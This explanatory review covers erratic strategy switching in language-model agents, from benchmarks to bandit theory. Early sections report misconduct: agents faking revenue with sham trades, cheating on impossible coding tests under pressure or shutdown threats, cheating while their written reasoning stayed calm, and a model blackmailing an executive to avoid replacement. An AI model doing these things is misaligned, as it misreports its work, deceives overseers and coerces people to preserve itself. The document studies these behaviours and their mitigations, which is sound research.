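*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a target that no available strategy can meet. Its simulated coffee trade has two rival roasters, each run by an AI agent. The researchers told both agents to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or lose their role. No model had earned that much in 30 days without a target. In all three runs with GPT-6 Astra in charge of both firms, the two agents sold each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, which let each firm record $30,000 of revenue. Claude Sonnet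 5.5 refused to take part in such trades when it ran the rival firm.

Sugiura and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, either prohibiting sham trades or warning of an audit. The sham trades stopped, and the agents began selling real coffee below cost. Average revenue was about $17,300, still short of the target, and the first roaster went from a profit of $187 to a loss of $2,065 with the audit warning and $3,896 with the prohibition. The instructions had described profit as irrelevant, so the agents could reasonably read them as allowing sales at a loss. The paper reports trades and earnings but doesn't include a count of how often the agents changed their pricing.

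For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass all five. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

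The effect of pressure was less clear than the differences between models. Ozer and Nti had planned to compare no pressure with two kinds of pressure combined, and that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They then looked at the two kinds separately. Among the three models that cheated, the cheating rate was 68% with no pressure, 86% with a history of repeated failure and criticism, and 67% with a threat of shutdown. This fits the idea that missed targets matter more than threats, but the separate analysis was not planned.

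Their most useful result for anyone setting targets came from adding another sentence. In it, they told the agents to put the specification first, leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, and assured them that such a report was acceptable. None of seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. The tests were still impossible to pass, but the agents now had an approved alternative to passing them.

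In 2026, Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then recorded the model's internal activity as it read the stories back. This gave them a pattern for each emotion concept, which they could strengthen or weaken while the model worked. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased cheating on tasks and strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced it. In some cases the model cheated while its written reasoning remained composed, so an auditor could not have detected the pattern from the log.

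Another test placed the model in a fictional office where it was about to be replaced. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed an executive in 22% of these tests, according to CMOtech US, a marketing technology site, and strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate. Both tests measured rule-breaking rather than strategy switching, but they show that an internal state resembling desperation can change what a model does, which makes an effect on switching plausible. Nobody has yet reported strengthening the pattern in an agent with two legitimate strategies and counting how often it switches between them.

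### Evidence closer to switching

The best-known report of an agent behaving badly under pressure is Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon. Some situations in the game made the model simulate "panic", and its reasoning became visibly worse. For long stretches it failed to use its pathfinder, a route-planning tool that had solved a difficult maze on the first try. The report does not count strategy switches or compare this behavior with calmer play. Failing to use a helpful tool also looks more like the narrowing that Staw and colleagues described than like constant experimentation.

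The same agent pursued a target that really was impossible. In remakes of the game, the player has to bring tea to a thirsty guard, but the original version that Gemini was playing contains no tea. The agent became fixated on the item anyway, so the unreachable goal led to lock-in. According to the report, such fixations were fairly common.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes erratic behaviour in simulated nuclear crises, at least one of which had a deadline. Models played the national leaders, and Gemini's opponents struggled to predict what it would do. But Gemini wrote that it was deliberately cultivating an image of irrationality, so its unpredictable moves may have been part of a consistent bargaining strategy. The paper is cautious about whether Gemini's description of itself was accurate. GPT-5.2 had a different problem in the same simulations, where it precisely identified a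 flaw in its own play and then carried on as before.

Impossible targets can also lead an agent to take bigger gambles. Suppose the shop could run a risky promotion that averages only $80 a day but has a standard deviation of $60. It would reach $150 on 12% of days, compared with 5% for strategy A, so an agent that cared only about reaching the target would prefer the promotion, even though it has the lowest average of the three options.

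Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) found such a shift in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* In their investment game, six models could leave safely or choose among three gambles, all of which lost money on average, so no strategy could be expected to make a profit. When the prompt asked the models to set their own profit goal, bankruptcies rose from about 19% of games to 36%, and the models chose the riskiest gamble more often. The share of games in which a model raised its target during play also rose, from 11–17% to 48–50%, and an agent that raises its target whenever it gets close can make any goal unreachable.

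A further experiment varied how often a model could change its stake on a slot machine. LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep its first stake, and in 85% when it could choose a new one every round. Part of the gap arose because the model also played for longer when it could change its stake. Lee and colleagues measured risk-taking, bankruptcy and changes in goals, using models that are now old and mostly small. The result still suggests that being free to revise a decision after every loss can do more damage than the size of the stakes.

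Failure alone doesn't always make a language model switch. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, the older models rarely switched after a loss, even when both options gave a reward only 25% of the time. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after 3% of their losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. However, the experiment set no target and applied no pressure.

How the agent hears about the failure may matter more. Before their coding tasks, Ozer and Nti gave seven models a questionnaire that offered smaller rewards immediately or larger ones later. A sentence about being under pressure raised the models' measured impatience 2.8-fold when it came at the start of a new conversation. When it came after the model had already answered, with a request to answer the same questions again, impatience rose 12.6-fold, and the model moved towards the immediate rewards in 87% of conversations.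 Ozer and Nti conclude that a model treats the repeated question as a request for a different answer.

The experiment did not repeat the question without mentioning pressure, so it can't show how much effect repetition alone would have had. It also recorded a single change in each conversation and gave no opportunity to change back. Even so, the set-up resembles a common way of managing an agent. An owner who writes every evening that sales are still below target, and asks what the agent plans to do, may be prompting a new strategy whether or not the old one was working.

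## Why language-model agents reopen settled decisions

A nightly message about poor sales can dislodge an agent's strategy because, in a basic agent, nothing holds the strategy in place. The agent works in a loop, and each pass produces the next decision from text:

1. The scaffold puts together a document containing the owner's instructions, a list of tools, a record of earlier steps and the latest results.
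2. The language model reads the document and writes some reasoning.
3. The model picks an action, such as setting a price.
4. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the reasoning, the action and its result to the record, and begins again.

Wan, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, treat the document as a context that grows with every step. In slightly simplified form, if Cₜ is everything the model reads at step t, and rₜ, aₜ and oₜ are the reasoning, action and observed result that follow, then:

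Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ + (rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

The model's parameters don't change between steps, so anything that carries over has to be in the text it is given. If the model wrote on Monday that the shop would compete on price for two weeks, on Tuesday that sentence appears among the sales figures and customer emails. The model can read it as a promise, a suggestion, or an outdated idea. An ordinary program would keep its strategy in a variable that changes only when a stated condition holds. A basic agent loop has no such restriction, though a scaffold can add one. The first version of RetailBench, for example, blocked changes to the day's strategy until the next morning.

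Wan and colleagues distinguish tactical reasoning, about how to carry out the current step, from strategic reasoning, about whether the plan needs to change. In a basic loop, one model does both, so an agent that sets prices may rethink its pricing policy whenever it makes a routine price change. If an agent has a 2% chance of reopening its strategy at each step, independently of the other steps, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of doing so at least once in 50 steps.

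Agents don't always take these chances to reconsider. Wan and colleagues found that single agents doing web research tended to persist with failing plans and were poor at recognising when to change them.

### Summaries that drop the reasons

The record grows with every step, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so scaffolds often replace older entries with a summary. Suppose an agent running a shop ended its discounts because, after postage, a quarter of the discounted orders lost money. A summary might shorten this to "Discounts ended Wednesday; now using premium pricing". After slow sales on Thursday, discounts look like a good idea again, because the record no longer includes the reason for ending them.

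The same thing can happen to a coding agent fixing a program that misreads dates. The agent changes the program to accept two-digit years, finds that this breaks the handling of old invoices, and reverses the edit. Thirty steps later, the summary records only that the date code is in its original state. The bug remains and accepting two-digit years still looks like the obvious fix, so the agent makes the same edit and breaks the handling of old invoices again.

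There is little direct evidence that summaries cause such reversals. The closest comes from COMPASS, which adds two helpers to the main agent. One monitors progress and can call for a new plan. The other condenses the history into short briefs on what has worked, what has failed and what remains uncertain. Wan and colleagues tried different models as the helper that writes the briefs, tested them on difficult web research questions, and had a language model judge the agents' decisions.

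| Model writing the briefs | Correct answers | Score for keeping valid plans | Score for changing failing plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.4% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model | 31.8% | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| None | 26.4% | 0.91 | 0.18 |

Wan and colleagues found that when the weaker model wrote the briefs, the agent revised its plans too often and abandoned more that were still sound. The poorer briefs may have left out the reasons for earlier choices, but the researchers did not check which facts were missing. Without any briefs, the agent instead kept returning to attempts that had already failed.

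### Counting reversals in code

Software is a good setting for studying reopened decisions because every edit leaves an exact record. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) tracks three commands that undo work: an editor's undo, one that restores a single file, and one that restores every edited file. An agent can also delete its new code without using these commands, so other studies compare successive versions of the program.

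*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 short algorithm programs and 10 larger student projects. A simulated user asked the agent ten times to refactor the code, which means improving its structure without changing what it does. The user never said what to change or why. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first round, but the agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 rounds.

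On the short programs, GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13 methods or other code elements that it had added earlier, compared with 1.5 for GPT-5.5. Models much less often restored an element after removing it. GPT-5.4-mini did this most, at 1.32 times per program, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each did it 0.02 times per program, or once across all 50 programs.

Claude Opus 4.8 reopened a different kind of decision, the decision to stop editing. It was the quickest to leave the short programs unchanged, first doing so after about three rounds on average. But it started editing again when the user kept asking, and the lines it changed after that first stop totaled 6.69 times the original program's length. The repeated request is a likelier cause than forgetting, which is unlikely because each session kept the whole conversation, including the agent's earlier explanations. Jiang and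 colleagues deliberately made their user unreasonable, so these figures measure how agents respond to pressure, not how often they reverse themselves in ordinary work.

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents repairing real bugs with no user pressing them. It examined 914 failed attempts in which the agent edited the right functions but still submitted a wrong fix. In 266 of these, the agent edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits survived. In another 97, it wrote something close to the correct fix and later overwrote or damaged it. Five of those 97 had at one point contained a fix identical to the reference solution.

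The 266 cases are a mixed group, because an agent that tries three bad fixes and discards each one for a good reason would also qualify. The pattern was more common in longer attempts, partly because a longer attempt gives an agent more time to make three edits. The 97 damaged fixes are better evidence of harmful reversals. They were equally common in short and long attempts, which counts against explaining them by the length of the record.

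A reversal can also be good practice. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found that agents reversed edits more often in failed attempts, and described some agents as oscillating "between inconsistent edits". But in one of its examples, an agent edits a file, runs the tests, sees them fail and restores the original, as a careful programmer would. Hard bugs also make both reversals and failure more likely, so the correlation doesn't show that reversals cause failure.

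The clearest sign that agents lose the reasons for earlier decisions comes from agents that take turns on the same code. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) counts a "redo" when one agent adds at least three lines, the other removes them, and the first restores them on its next turn. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook a predecessor's edits for a failed attempt at their own task, when those edits served a separate requirement. Giving agents the edit history had the unwelcome effect of making it easier for them to restore their own earlier version, since it showed what had changed but not why the changes should stay.

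Some agents hardly ever return to an earlier approach. *TraceML* (2026) followed agents through long machine-learning projects and counted a return only when a new version was more similar to an earlier version than to the one just before it. The agents recovered from drops in their scores at least as often as people did, and OpenAI's Codex recovered from 89% of them, but they repaired their current approach and almost never returned to an earlier one. So not all language-model agents constantly reopen settled decisions, even over long projects.

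### Leaving a promising idea too soon

A model can also change direction many times before it takes a single action. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they often switch approaches along the way. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "underthinking" for leaving an approach before exploring it properly. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 went through 74 separate thoughts on a geometry problem, each about 150 tokens long.

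One study measured underthinking by using a language model to divide each model's reasoning into thoughts, then counting the thoughts shorter than a chosen length, such as 100 tokens. All six models studied produced these short thoughts, and they produced more of them on harder problems and when the final answer was wrong.

The link between switching and wrong answers is weaker than it sounds, because the measure is the number of short thoughts, not their proportion. Longer responses have room for more short thoughts, and models write more when they are stuck. On a set of competition problems, the smallest model wrote about 15,000 tokens on average but only 6,400 when it got the answer right. Difficulty may therefore cause both the switching and the errors.

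Getting a model to continue with an idea is a better test. Earlier in 2025, *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, had proposed a simple way to do this. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method makes a model less likely to produce words that signal a change of approach. In their comparison, it raised the smallest model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 28.9% to 31.3%.

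SmartSwitch is more selective. It watches for phrases such as "Alternatively" and passes the idea that the model is leaving to a second model, which scores how promising it is. If the score is above 0.70, the software deletes the text after the switch, inserts a prompt encouraging the model to explore the idea further, and lets it continue. It does this at most three times per problem. On the same examination, all five models improved at this threshold, but most of the gain disappeared when the threshold moved by 0.01:

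| Model | No intervention | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.69 or 0.71 (same score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | 86.7% | 73.3% |

At thresholds of 0.69 and 0.71, three of the five models did worse than with no intervention. It is hard to see why such a small change would matter so much. The exam has only 30 problems, and every SmartSwitch score in the table matches a whole number of correct answers. That would be a remarkable coincidence if each score were an average over 32 attempts, as the paper reports. The gains at 0.70 may be largely due to chance.

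A version of SmartSwitch intervened at every change of approach, up to the same limit of three interventions, without judging the abandoned idea. On the 2025 examination, this version lowered the smallest model's score from 20.0% to 18.9%, while the standard SmartSwitch raised it to 36.7%. Encouraging a model to persist helps only if there is a way to tell good ideas from bad ones.

This makes the method difficult to apply to a shop. The scoring model can evaluate a line of algebra from the text alone, but evaluating a pricing policy takes weeks of noisy sales data. SmartSwitch can also delete the text after a bad switch, losing only computing time, whereas a shop can't take back a discount that its customers have already seen.

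An agent can also reason restlessly and still behave consistently. It could consider ten pricing policies every morning and choose the same one each time. It would become erratic only if its final choice depended on which idea it happened to be considering when it stopped. A small experiment by Jiang and colleagues hints at a connection between reasoning and erratic behaviour. They ran GPT-5.5 on a single short program, ten times at each of five levels of reasoning effort. At higher levels it reversed and rebuilt more of its own work, so more reasoning doesn't necessarily make an agent steadier.

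### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's record also contains its own past behaviour, which the model may imitate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), using a task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

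Nearly all the models Sinha and colleagues tested got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. This wasn't just the result of an early mistake carrying forward, because they counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

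Accuracy could have declined because the record grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the models' past answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. If the invented history was entirely correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from length, and any further decline as the share of errors rose was due to the errors.

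Both effects appeared. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but they too became less accurate as the errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

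Reasoning models largely avoided the problem. When Qwen3 models wrote out their thinking before each answer, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct results instead of likely continuations. Another is that the record kept their past answers but not their past reasoning, so they reasoned from scratch on each turn.

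If the second explanation is right, scaffold designers who remove old reasoning may protect a model from its past mistakes, but they also remove the reasons for its past decisions. This drawback doesn't show up in the addition task, because the model needs only the latest total and the next number. That is also why limiting the record to the most recent turns improved results there. A shop agent that could see only the last few days would lose its old errors, but it would also lose its explanation of why it had stopped discounting.

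Sinha and colleagues studied arithmetic mistakes, not changes of strategy, but by extension a record full of reversals might make another reversal more likely. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) found behaviour of this kind in two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The models managed simple quantities for 100 steps, for example by harvesting a resource that regrows or keeping a level near a target. They often performed sensibly for tens of steps and then began repeating their own past actions, sometimes swinging back and forth for no reason, although their context was far from full. The researchers found these patterns by reading the logs and give no count of the swings.

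Past errors can instead lead an agent to stick with a failing approach. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failed attempts at more realistic agent tasks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, such as endlessly rewording the same search. This evidence suggests that self-conditioning reinforces whatever pattern is already in the record, which may or may not be erratic switching.

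### Why a notepad may not help

If agents reopen decisions because they have lost track of what already happened, letting them take notes seems likely to help. Khanal and colleagues tested this in the study that introduced the meltdown detector. Half of the attempts used a plain decision loop. In the other half, the agent could also save "key observations" to a notepad, which the scaffold showed it in full on every turn.

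The notepad did not improve any of the ten models' scores on tasks that would take a person more than half an hour. The score was the weighted share of each task that the agent completed, from 0 to 1. With the notepad, Kimi K2.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral Small 3.2 from 0.71 to 0.58, while MiniMax M2.5 stayed at 0.88. The paper classes the notepad as harmful for six models and neutral for four, but it applies these labels inconsistently, counting a fall of 0.03 as neutral for DeepSeek V3 and harmful for GLM-4.5 Air.

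Khanal and colleagues blame the overhead. Writing a note uses one of a limited number of steps, and a growing notepad takes up space on every turn. The agents could also already read the conversation history, so many notes would have repeated it. The briefs in COMPASS replaced a long history instead of adding to it, which may be why they helped. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

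The result doesn't rule out every kind of written record. Khanal and colleagues measured how much of each task the agents completed, not how often they reversed a decision. Their tasks, such as repairing a program or merging several documents, have a definite end and rarely require a standing policy. None of the ten models they tested is among today's strongest.

There is also a difference between recording what happened and recording what the agent decided. A notepad of observations for the shop might contain this entry:

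> Thursday's takings were $84.

A record of commitments might contain this one:

> We will keep premium pricing until 14 June. We ended discounts because a quarter of discounted orders lost money after postage. We will reconsider if postage falls below $3 an order or cash falls below $500.

The first entry gives the agent another disappointing number. When daily takings vary by chance, a longer list of them contains more bad days, and the agent could treat any of these as an excuse to switch. The second entry states in advance which facts would justify a change, and these don't include a quiet Thursday. It also records the objection to discounts, so the agent can check whether it still applies.

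A model may reinterpret even a well-written commitment unless the scaffold enforces it. The scaffold could block changes to the pricing policy before 14 June unless one of the two conditions held. Kim and colleagues propose a similar lock for coding agents, which would freeze an edit once it passes the existing tests. They resubmitted the five fixes that had matched the reference solution before the agents destroyed them, and all five passed the full set of tests. The lost work was therefore worth saving, but the researchers had identified those fixes by comparing them with the known answer. A working agent would have only the existing tests, which an incomplete fix can also pass.

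A lock of this kind helps only if the reason for the decision is sound. A scaffold that enforced Claude Opus 4.8's notes in MerchantBench would have made the model's false belief about demand harder to correct.

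## Exploring, committing, and committing too early

An agent has to test its options before it has a good reason to commit to one. Testing costs money, because a day spent on the worse strategy earns less than a day on the better one. Mathematicians have studied this trade-off for almost a century as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machines once called one-armed bandits.

In the basic version, a gambler faces several machines with different average payouts. The gambler doesn't know the averages, plays one machine at a time and sees only what that machine pays. Each option is called an arm. Exploration means trying an arm to learn about it, and exploitation means using the arm that looks best so far. The invented shop is a bandit with two arms. Strategy A averages $100 a day and strategy B averages $90, both with a standard deviation of $30.

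Regret is the reward lost compared with always having used the best option. Over T days, if μ* is the best strategy's average and μₜ is the average of the strategy the agent used on day t, expected regret is:

R(T) = Tμ* − E[μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T]

In the shop, this is $10 for each day the agent is expected to spend on B. The agent that switched after every day below $95 spent 43% of its days on B, so its regret over a year was about $1,580. Its switching costs were higher, at about $2,690.

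### Testing once and then committing

The simplest sensible approach is explore-then-commit:

1. Choose a test length of m days.
2. Use A for m days and B for m days.
3. Compare the two averages.
4. Use the winner for the rest of the year.

Testing puts the agent on B for m days, which costs $10m. If it then picks the wrong strategy, it loses another $10 on each remaining day. The expected regret over 365 days is therefore:

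R = 10m + 10(365 − 2m) × Φ(−(10/30)√(m/2))

The last factor is the chance that luck puts B ahead at the end of the test.

| Days testing each strategy | Chance of choosing A | Expected regret over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | $1,487 |
| 7 | 73% | $1,005 |
| 14 | 81% | $777 |
| 36 | 92% | $590 |
| 56 | 96% | $658 |
| 112 | 99% | $1,129 |

The best test takes 36 days per strategy. Testing each strategy for 112 days gives more convincing evidence but leaves the shop only 141 days to use the answer. The agent also switches at most twice in the year, so its switching costs are no more than $30.

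The best test length depends on the gap between the strategies, which the agent is still trying to discover. If the gap were $30 a day, the best test would take 11 days per strategy, and the regret would be about $430. Testing for 36 days instead of 11 would raise the regret to about $1,080.

Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, worked out how much this approach loses by committing. They compared three kinds of agent. The first tests for a length of time fixed in advance, then commits permanently. The second also commits permanently, but stops testing when the evidence is strong enough. The third can change its choice at any time. When results have a standard deviation of 1 and the gap is Δ, the lowest achievable regret over a very long run is close to log(T)/Δ times a constant given in the table.

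| | Fixed test length | Flexible test length, then commit | No permanent commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gap unknown | No suitable length | 4 | 2 |

Permanent commitment doubles regret whether or not the agent knows how much better one option is than the other. An agent that can't correct a mistake later has to be very sure before it commits, so it keeps testing the worse option when an agent that can change its mind could already have started favouring the leader.

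These constants describe very long runs and don't predict one year's takings. Applied to the shop, the formula for a fixed test gives a loss of about $2,120, which is more than the $1,825 an agent would lose on average if it picked a strategy by coin toss and never tested. The result also assumes that switching is free. It shows that an irreversible commitment increases losses even in the simplest setting, but not that a shop should reconsider its strategy every morning.

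A planned second round of testing can remove the penalty. In *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020), the agent commits to one option, then returns to the one it rejected and tries it for longer before committing again. With two options and a long enough run, this does as well as never committing.

### Rules that keep checking

Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules handle exploration without separate test periods. The agent gives each option a score made up of its average result so far and a bonus for uncertainty, then uses the option with the highest score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, give a standard version:

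score = average + C × √(log t / N)

Here t is the number of days so far, N is the number of days on which the agent has used that option, and C sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the shop agent uses C = $30. After 40 days, it has used A 30 times, averaging $97, and B 10 times, averaging $92. The scores are:

A: 97 + 30 × √(3.69 / 30) = $107.50

B: 92 + 30 × √(3.69 / 10) = $110.20

The agent tries B despite its lower average because ten days are too few to estimate that average well. B's bonus shrinks as the agent uses it, so if B's average stays at $92, A has the higher score again after four more days.

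Thompson sampling has a similar effect but relies on random draws. For each option, the agent keeps a range of plausible average rewards, draws one value at random from each range and uses the option with the highest draw. An option it has rarely tried has a wide range, so that option occasionally gets the highest draw and is tried again.

The agent goes back to B because it has much less evidence about B than about A. In a log, this could look like thrashing, because the agent has no new sales figures for B when it switches. But it goes back to the worse option less often as the evidence accumulates, whereas a thrashing agent keeps switching at the same rate.

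### When every switch costs money

UCB and Thompson sampling can switch many times in the first few weeks, and each switch costs the shop $15. How much this matters depends on whether each day's luck is independent. If it is, the agent can test each strategy in one long stretch and learn what it needs with very few switches. According to *An Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits with Switching Costs* (2021), switching costs don't change the rate at which the unavoidable regret grows in this case.

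Switching costs do change how fast regret grows in the adversarial setting, which assumes nothing about where results come from. An imaginary opponent fixes every round's result in advance to make learning as hard as possible. When switching is free, the regret that no agent can avoid grows in proportion to T^(1/2), where T is the number of rounds. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that with a fixed cost per switch, it grows as T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and those factors, regret is 100 instead of 32 over 1,000 rounds, and 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million.

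Suppose the town's spending drifts by much more than $10 a day over the months, raising and lowering the takings from both strategies together. If the agent uses A throughout March and B throughout April, the difference between the two months mostly reflects changes in the town. Comparing the last day of A with the first day of B is better, because the town has had little time to change. The agent therefore learns which strategy is better only by switching, and it has to pay for each switch.

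Dekel and colleagues proved this by making the gap between the options very small, about T^(−1/3) per round. The information from one switch is proportional to the square of the gap, so the agent needs about T^(2/3) switches to identify the better option. If it makes that many, its switching costs total about T^(2/3). If it makes far fewer, it can't tell the options apart and loses about T^(−1/3) per round on a large share of the T rounds, which also totals about T^(2/3).

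An agent that could see what every option would have earned each day would escape this, because its unavoidable regret would still grow only as T^(1/2), even with switching costs. An owner who runs different strategies in two similar branches gets some of this advantage.

EXP3, a popular learning algorithm, achieves T^(1/2) regret over T rounds when switching carries no penalty. Dekel and colleagues showed that an opponent can force it to switch a number of times almost proportional to T. An agent's near-constant switching can therefore come from a good algorithm whose designer didn't include a penalty for switching.

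Working in blocks is a simple remedy. In the method of Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, the agent keeps one option for a whole block of τ rounds, and the learning algorithm then receives the block's average as if it were a single result. The algorithm makes only T/τ decisions, so it can't switch more often than that. If each switch costs 1, the total is at most about:

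√(Tτ) + T/τ

Longer blocks increase the first term because the agent learns more slowly, and reduce the second because it switches less. Over 1,000 rounds, the total is 1,032 with blocks of one round, 200 with blocks of ten and 326 with blocks of 100. The best length grows as T^(1/3), which produces the T^(2/3) regret. The formula in *Better Best of Both Worlds Bounds for Bandits with Switching Costs* (2022) implies that blocks should be four times as long if the switching cost is eight times as high.

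*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, November 2026) settled the remaining logarithmic factor. The exact rate is (T/log T)^(2/3) for a fixed number of options, slightly better than simple blocks can achieve. Gan's algorithm still works in blocks, but it switches at random times within them and gives the most weight to results close to a switch. The proof establishes the growth rate but not the constants, so it doesn't show that a shop would gain anything from the refinement in one year.

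### Tests that need many consistent steps

In a bandit problem, trying an option once gives a usable result. But many strategies pay off only after a series of consistent actions, and random experiments can then fail almost completely. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding good results, often relies on such experiments through "dithering", in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best but sometimes deviates at random for a single step.

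*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) shows the problem with a chain of states. At each step, the correct action moves the agent along the chain and the wrong one ends the attempt. The only reward is at the far end. Until the agent reaches it, neither action has earned anything, so a dithering agent has no reason to prefer either and chooses at random. If the chain needs ten correct choices, a random attempt succeeds with probability 1/2¹⁰, so the agent needs 1,024 attempts on average. With 20 choices, it needs more than a million.

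Now suppose the agent adopts a complete hypothesis at the start of each attempt, such as "there is a reward at the end, and these ten actions lead to it", and follows it until the attempt ends. If the hypothesis fails at the fourth step, the agent learns the correct fourth action and uses it in its next hypothesis. Each failure corrects one step, so the agent needs six attempts on average and at most 11.

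Osband, Blundell and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016). Their agent learns several estimates of how valuable each action is. As *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) describes it, the agent picks one estimate at random and acts on it for a whole episode, such as one game. Osband and colleagues report that this method can learn exponentially faster than any form of dithering, and that it improved learning on most of the Atari games they tested.

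Early losses make dithering even less effective. In an example from *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), an agent loses reward with each step towards a chest that may hold treasure or a bomb. These losses bias a dithering agent against moving towards the chest, so it tends not to find out what is inside.

The shop's slow-starting strategy, which looks bad for its first two weeks, has the same structure. An agent that picked one of three strategies at random each morning would have about one chance in 4.8 million of using the slow starter on 14 given days in a row. If it instead guessed that customers need two weeks to get used to the strategy, and kept using it for three weeks, it would find out on its first try. Testing this strategy requires commitment because an agent that keeps interrupting it never sees its value.

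Language models can explore in this way if the software around them enforces it. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, divided the work among three models. One writes a plausible hypothesis about the environment, another acts on it for a whole episode, and the third updates the agent's beliefs afterwards. They tested the agent on a short river where swimming downstream earns a reward of 0.005 and reaching the upstream end earns 1. Each upstream stroke succeeds only 35% of the time.

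With OpenAI's o1-mini, the three-part agent did about as well as a conventional algorithm built on the same principle. An agent that wrote itself advice after each episode gave up on swimming upstream and settled for the small reward. Another, which only reread its past episodes, settled for it in 60% of trials. The three-part agent also failed with the older GPT-4o, so its benefit depended on the model. Planning problems returned when the river was longer.

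### A single seller looking for the right price

A shop can also stop learning while its forecasts are perfectly accurate. Suppose a seller charges $10 for a box of soap and sells 40 boxes a day. The seller believes that each extra dollar on the price would lose four sales:

believed sales = 80 − 4 × price

In fact, each extra dollar would lose only two:

actual sales = 60 − 2 × price

Both formulas give 40 sales at $10, so the daily figures keep confirming the seller's belief. Under that belief, $10 is also the best price, earning $400 a day, but the true best price is $15, which would earn $450. The seller cannot discover the mistake by collecting or analysing more data at $10.

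Only a different price can separate the two formulas, and a large change does so much faster than a small one. Assume that daily sales vary with a standard deviation of 8 boxes, and that the seller already knows average sales at $10 from long experience. Using the same standard of evidence as the shop's 112-day test:

| Test price | Believed sales | Actual sales | Days needed | Loss the seller expects from the test |
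|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.50 | 38 | 39 | 396 | $396 |
| $12 | 32 | 36 | 25 | $400 |
| $15 | 20 | 30 | 4 | $400 |

The expected loss is almost the same in every row, since a bolder price loses more per day but needs fewer days. A seller who always chooses the price that looks best will not run any of these tests, because each one appears to lose about $400. But the $15 test would make money, at $450 a day.

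An agent that adjusts its price by a few cents every day can therefore have a high switch rate and learn almost nothing. It would learn more from one four-day test at $15, which takes at most two price changes, than from a year at $10.50. If demand drifts, the seller needs several such tests spread over the year, since a result from January may be wrong by June. The calculation also assumes that no competitor reacts to the test.

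### Language models that settle too early

Early tests of language models on bandit problems mostly found too little exploration. Chen and colleagues report that Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed in 2024 that models tended to favour known rewards over exploring, although some prompts helped GPT-4. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) gave models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations three levers with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. The models often pulled the first lever every turn. In their written reasoning, they seemed to regard its payout as high in absolute terms and concluded that they had found the best strategy. Lucassen and colleagues had to change the prompt to encourage them to try the others.

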